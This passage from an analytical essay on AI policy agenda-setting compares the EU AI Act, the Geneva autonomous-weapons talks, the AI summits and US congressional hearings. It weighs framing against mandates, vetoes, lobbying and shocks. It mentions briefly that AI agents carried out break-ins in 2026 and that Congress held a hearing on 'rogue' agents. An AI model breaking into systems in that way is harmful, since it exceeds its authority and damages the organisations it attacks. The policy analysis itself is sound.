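| A few powerful states block topics | A topic fails where those states have a veto and advances where a majority decides | A topic outside the frame fails even without a veto |
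| Events reset agendas | Every forum takes up a new danger soon after a shock | Each forum takes up the part that fits its frame |
| Actors choose the frame or forum that suits them | Their demands stay constant while their arguments change | Their demands change too |

### How far mandates reach

When the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, its treaty basis was the same as in 2024, but the official emphasis had shifted from protecting people to reducing the burden on companies. Legislators postponed the main duties but kept most of them, including the rights impact assessment. This is roughly what one would expect if the legal basis mattered more than the rhetoric. Framing changed the subject more at the summits, which no treaty constrains. Catastrophic risks nearly vanished from the final text within 15 months of the Bletchley summit.

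But a mandate usually allows several options. Article 114 did not require the Commission to write a product law, and the weapons convention did not require the Geneva parties to leave ethics out of the expertise they asked for.

The people who write a mandate may also build their own frame into it. The Bletchley governments' request for a scientific report on frontier AI kept their frame in place after later hosts had moved on, so it is hard to treat that mandate as an explanation separate from framing.

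### Vetoes

The veto explanation fits the Geneva conference of November 2026, which avoided the word "negotiate" at Russia's insistence. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American as well as Russian opposition. Halfway through the conference, 98 governments wanted a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Three weeks earlier, Russia and the United States had lost by 163 votes to five in a General Assembly committee that decides by majority. The governments and the weapons were largely the same, so the voting rule must explain most of the difference.

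A veto explains the legal form and pace of the talks better than it explains what they covered. Police use of autonomous weapons was missing from the Geneva draft long before the final votes, and the convention covers only armed conflict, which is enough to explain the omission. A veto also doesn't help explain the summits' choice of topics, since the Paris text left out discrimination although no government had a veto.

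### Lobbying over the AI Act

The most detailed figures on access to EU legislators come from *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence. When the group collected the data in October 2023, Members of the European Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI that year. Of these, 185 (67%) were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% between 2019 and 2022. Civil society's share fell from 13% to about 10%. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with a research body.

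Only one of the seven speakers at the Parliament's joint hearing in March 2022 came from industry, so public witness lists are a poor guide to whom legislators heard in private. Companies could also afford more detailed work. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that set out the three institutions' positions side by side and added its own wording for dozens of articles.

The campaigners' count is limited to meetings whose registered description mentioned AI, and it counts a short courtesy call the same as a long technical briefing. In a joint statement the following March, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put industry's share of the Commission's meetings at 78% but did not explain why the earlier figures give 87%.

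Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?* found that the present Commission held 16% of its meetings, on all subjects, with civil society. Transparency International also campaigns on lobbying, and its figures cover a later period, but 16% is close to the 12% for AI in 2023. Companies get most of the meetings in Brussels whatever the subject, so there may be nothing special about AI or its framing.

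The digital industry's spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), which reports a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. These totals cover all EU digital laws.

Access to policymakers did not always get companies what they wanted. In October 2023 Google asked the negotiators to reject a special category for the most advanced models, but the final Act has one. In a 2024 statement, Corporate Europe Observatory described general-purpose AI as largely exempt from the rules. This is too strong, since providers of the most capable models must evaluate them and report serious incidents. The statement is more convincing on the removal of the fundamental rights checks that the Parliament had wanted for these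 models. It also records 12 high-level meetings between the German AI company Aleph Alpha and the German government in the six months before Germany opposed strict rules.

The timing suggests that lobbyists were often reacting to the agenda. The busiest month, with 67 meetings, was March 2023, when the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk.

In the United States, companies supplied less written evidence than their access might suggest. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses submitted the most comments, 709, but in comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about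 eight times as many research articles.

If companies controlled regulators mainly by flooding them with technical material, we would expect the opposite. The result doesn't rule out influence by other routes, and companies have large advantages in lobbying and congressional testimony, as Tran and colleagues note. Tran and colleagues also left out more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and did not test whether citations changed any rule.

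Who responds to a government's request for comments also depends on how the government asks. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares AI consultations in three countries. They drew different mixes of respondents, which the paper attributes to outreach, consultation design and local concerns. In Australia, 36% of the responses came from individuals and 24% from firms.

The claim that industry dominates under every frame therefore holds better for lobbying meetings than for witness panels. Companies' share of witnesses ranged from zero at the Senate Homeland Security hearings to about half at Schumer's national security forum.

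### Whom Congress invites, and when

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. Officials from federal agencies were the largest group, at 25%. Companies, farm groups and trade associations together made up 17%, think tanks and universities 8%, and citizens without an organisation less than 3%.

They then studied legislative hearings in the House of Representatives to see when these proportions change. Committees considering a specific bill invited more witnesses and a wider mix, with more from unions, trade associations and membership groups, who can tell politicians how the people affected will react. At hearings without a bill, committees invited more officials, researchers and company representatives, who can explain the subject.

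Party control also mattered. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of officials fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share from think tanks and universities rose by about two points. The gap in invitations to officials appeared mainly on issues the president had stressed in State of the Union addresses. *Hearings on the Hill*, a later book by the same three political scientists, argues more broadly that competition for control of government shapes what legislators learn.

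They also found that after a new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the two House committees that had relied on it most invited fewer researchers, at least 24% below the earlier average. The office had advised Congress on science since the 1970s, and its staff had helped committees find and judge experts. Without them, the committees may have had more difficulty doing so. The size of the effect is uncertain because the affected group included only two committees.

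A chair's party, the stage of a bill and the number of staff can change a witness list even when the frame stays the same. But the two Homeland Security hearings of 2023, one on national security and the other on the philosophy of AI, were 50 days apart, under the same president and the same Senate majority. A change in party control therefore cannot explain why their witnesses had such different careers.

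Ban and colleagues would have placed all six witnesses in one category because they all worked for think tanks or universities. Counting witnesses by employer can therefore miss the change that the framing claim predicts. A follow-up project, *Scientists in Congress*, extends the records to 2022, but most congressional hearings on AI came later.

### Does the public lead Congress?

Policymakers might also pick up a frame from the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts on AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used keywords to identify three frames: economic innovation, ethics, and competition with other countries. A message could contain more than one.

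Schiff compared the groups with two kinds of time-series model. He used one, ARIMA, to test whether busy weeks for the public were also busy weeks for Congress, after accounting for the pattern in each group's own activity. The table gives the ARIMA estimates for a week in which public posting was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large but ordinary rise.

| Frame | Usual posts by Congress per week | Extra posts | Increase | p-value |
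|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts on AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

The other model (vector autoregression, or VAR) includes the public, Congress and the newspaper together, and tests whether one group's posts from the previous two weeks help predict another's current posts. The results were similar. The public led Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, while Congress had little effect on the public. Schiff found no special public influence on ethics, where advocates of public participation most expected it.

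The ethics result is less clear than the summary suggests. The estimated increase of 13% is not tiny, but members of Congress wrote only about two such posts a week, so a modest effect is hard to distinguish from chance. The data are weak evidence for or against an influence on ethics.

Neither model can establish cause. If a company released an impressive product, and enthusiasts posted about it that day and congressional offices a week later, the public would appear to lead Congress, although both were responding to the company. Schiff left out such events and warned against a causal reading. People who use the hashtag #AI are also unlikely to represent the public, and a post takes a politician much less effort than a hearing or a vote.

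The descriptive figures show a different pattern for ethics. Its share of Congress's AI posts rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, while its share of the public's posts rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress probably picked up the subject from someone other than the public, perhaps researchers, campaigners or journalists. But *Looking through a policy window*, a study of the federal AI agenda, concludes that ethics advocates succeeded only partly, because officials added ethics to an existing strategy centred on innovation.

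An experiment gives better evidence of cause, because the researcher decides who receives which message. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* describes emails about AI policy that researchers and a think tank sent to more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some described the organisation. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that the stories were as persuasive as the expert information. This is good evidence that presentation affects legislators' interest, even on a technical subject, but it does not show that interest in an email leads to a hearing or to a different list of witnesses.

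### Two shocks

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the break-ins by AI agents between July and September 2026 were visible to all four forums at once.

| Forum | Before ChatGPT | In the year after | After the 2026 break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN weapons talks | Autonomous weapons and humanitarian law | The same subject | The same subject, with a new mandate to write an instrument |
| EU | High-risk uses, with general-purpose AI already in dispute | Separate duties for general-purpose models | Enforcement and standards under existing law |
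| AI summits | None | Bletchley, on frontier AI | No summit yet; Britain proposed a separate agreement on human control |
| US Congress | Innovation, ethics and increasingly competition with China | Hearings on licensing, deepfakes and jobs; nine private forums | A private briefing on extreme risks and a hearing on "rogue" agents |

In Brussels, ChatGPT's release made an existing dispute more urgent. Its effect on the summits was probably larger, since it is hard to imagine a British prime minister convening company heads at Bletchley without the excitement of the previous year. The release also best explains why all these governments became interested at about the same time.

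The weapons talks barely changed after either shock. In the two months to late October 2026, diplomats discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva, cluster munitions in Laos and a range of arms issues in New York (Fruet, 2026, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*). Much of this work follows a fixed calendar. The Geneva group's definition still excluded AI systems that suggest targets even after armies had used them in wars, which were much closer to the group's subject than a break-in at a software company.

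Where the 2026 break-ins reached the agenda, they help to explain why Hawley and Burnham spoke when they did, but not why Hawley wanted lawsuits and Burnham wanted an international principle. It is too early to say how long the effect will last, because the EU and the Geneva group usually take years to change their rules.

### Choosing a frame or a forum

The strongest evidence that politicians fit frames to their aims is that Hawley favored company liability at both his chatbot hearing and his hearing on rogue agents. Russia similarly prefers to discuss weapons in a forum that decides by consensus, which protects it.

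Kajava, Gonzalez Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Justifying AI Regulation*, found that companies, academics, campaigners and public bodies used similar justifications in their responses to the AI Act but wanted different things. They suggest that the participants either shared an idea of what counted as a good argument or chose tactically the arguments they thought would work. If opponents use the same frame, an observer cannot infer a person's position from it. The frame still affects the debate, because everyone has to argue in the same terms, and people whose concerns do not fit those terms are less likely to be heard.

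The strategic explanation also fits poorly with people whose demands changed from one forum to another. In 2022 Tegmark asked the European Parliament to extend a product rule on accuracy and robustness. In November 2026, according to Løvold, he complained that consensus in Geneva had produced an "empty agreement" on weapons. He wanted limits on powerful AI in both places but had to ask each forum for something it could deliver. Clark's case is less clear. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so he may have wanted the export controls he recommended at the June 2025 House hearing on China anyway. Altman's turn against licensing between 2023 and 2025 is also hard to classify, because the frame, OpenAI's interests and the party in power had all changed.

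### How much is left for framing

Events and governments' interests best explain when a forum takes up AI, while mandates and vetoes best explain what legal form the result can take. Money explains much of the private access but less of the public record. After accounting for these factors, the clearest effect of framing is a smaller one, on which experts and measures a forum chooses within the limits already set by law and politics.

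Three cases support that narrower claim. The Homeland Security hearings drew different kinds of experts and produced different proposals under nearly the same conditions, although different senators chaired them. The drafters of the EU's code of practice removed discrimination from the risks that every company must assess, and independent researchers then built an index around the remaining four. In Seoul, ministers put energy and jobs on the programme but planned thresholds only for dangers that safety researchers already knew how to test for. Industry pressure may have contributed to the EU drafters' decision, so even this evidence is open to other explanations.

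Researchers could test this better by extending the congressional witness records past 2022, sorting the AI hearings by frame, and comparing hearings held by the same chair in the same Congress, with and without a bill. They would need to record each witness's career and field as well as current employer. If the witnesses' expertise still varied with the frame, the rival explanations would be much less plausible. If it did not, the Homeland Security pair would look like a coincidence, or like two chairs inviting people they already wanted to hear.
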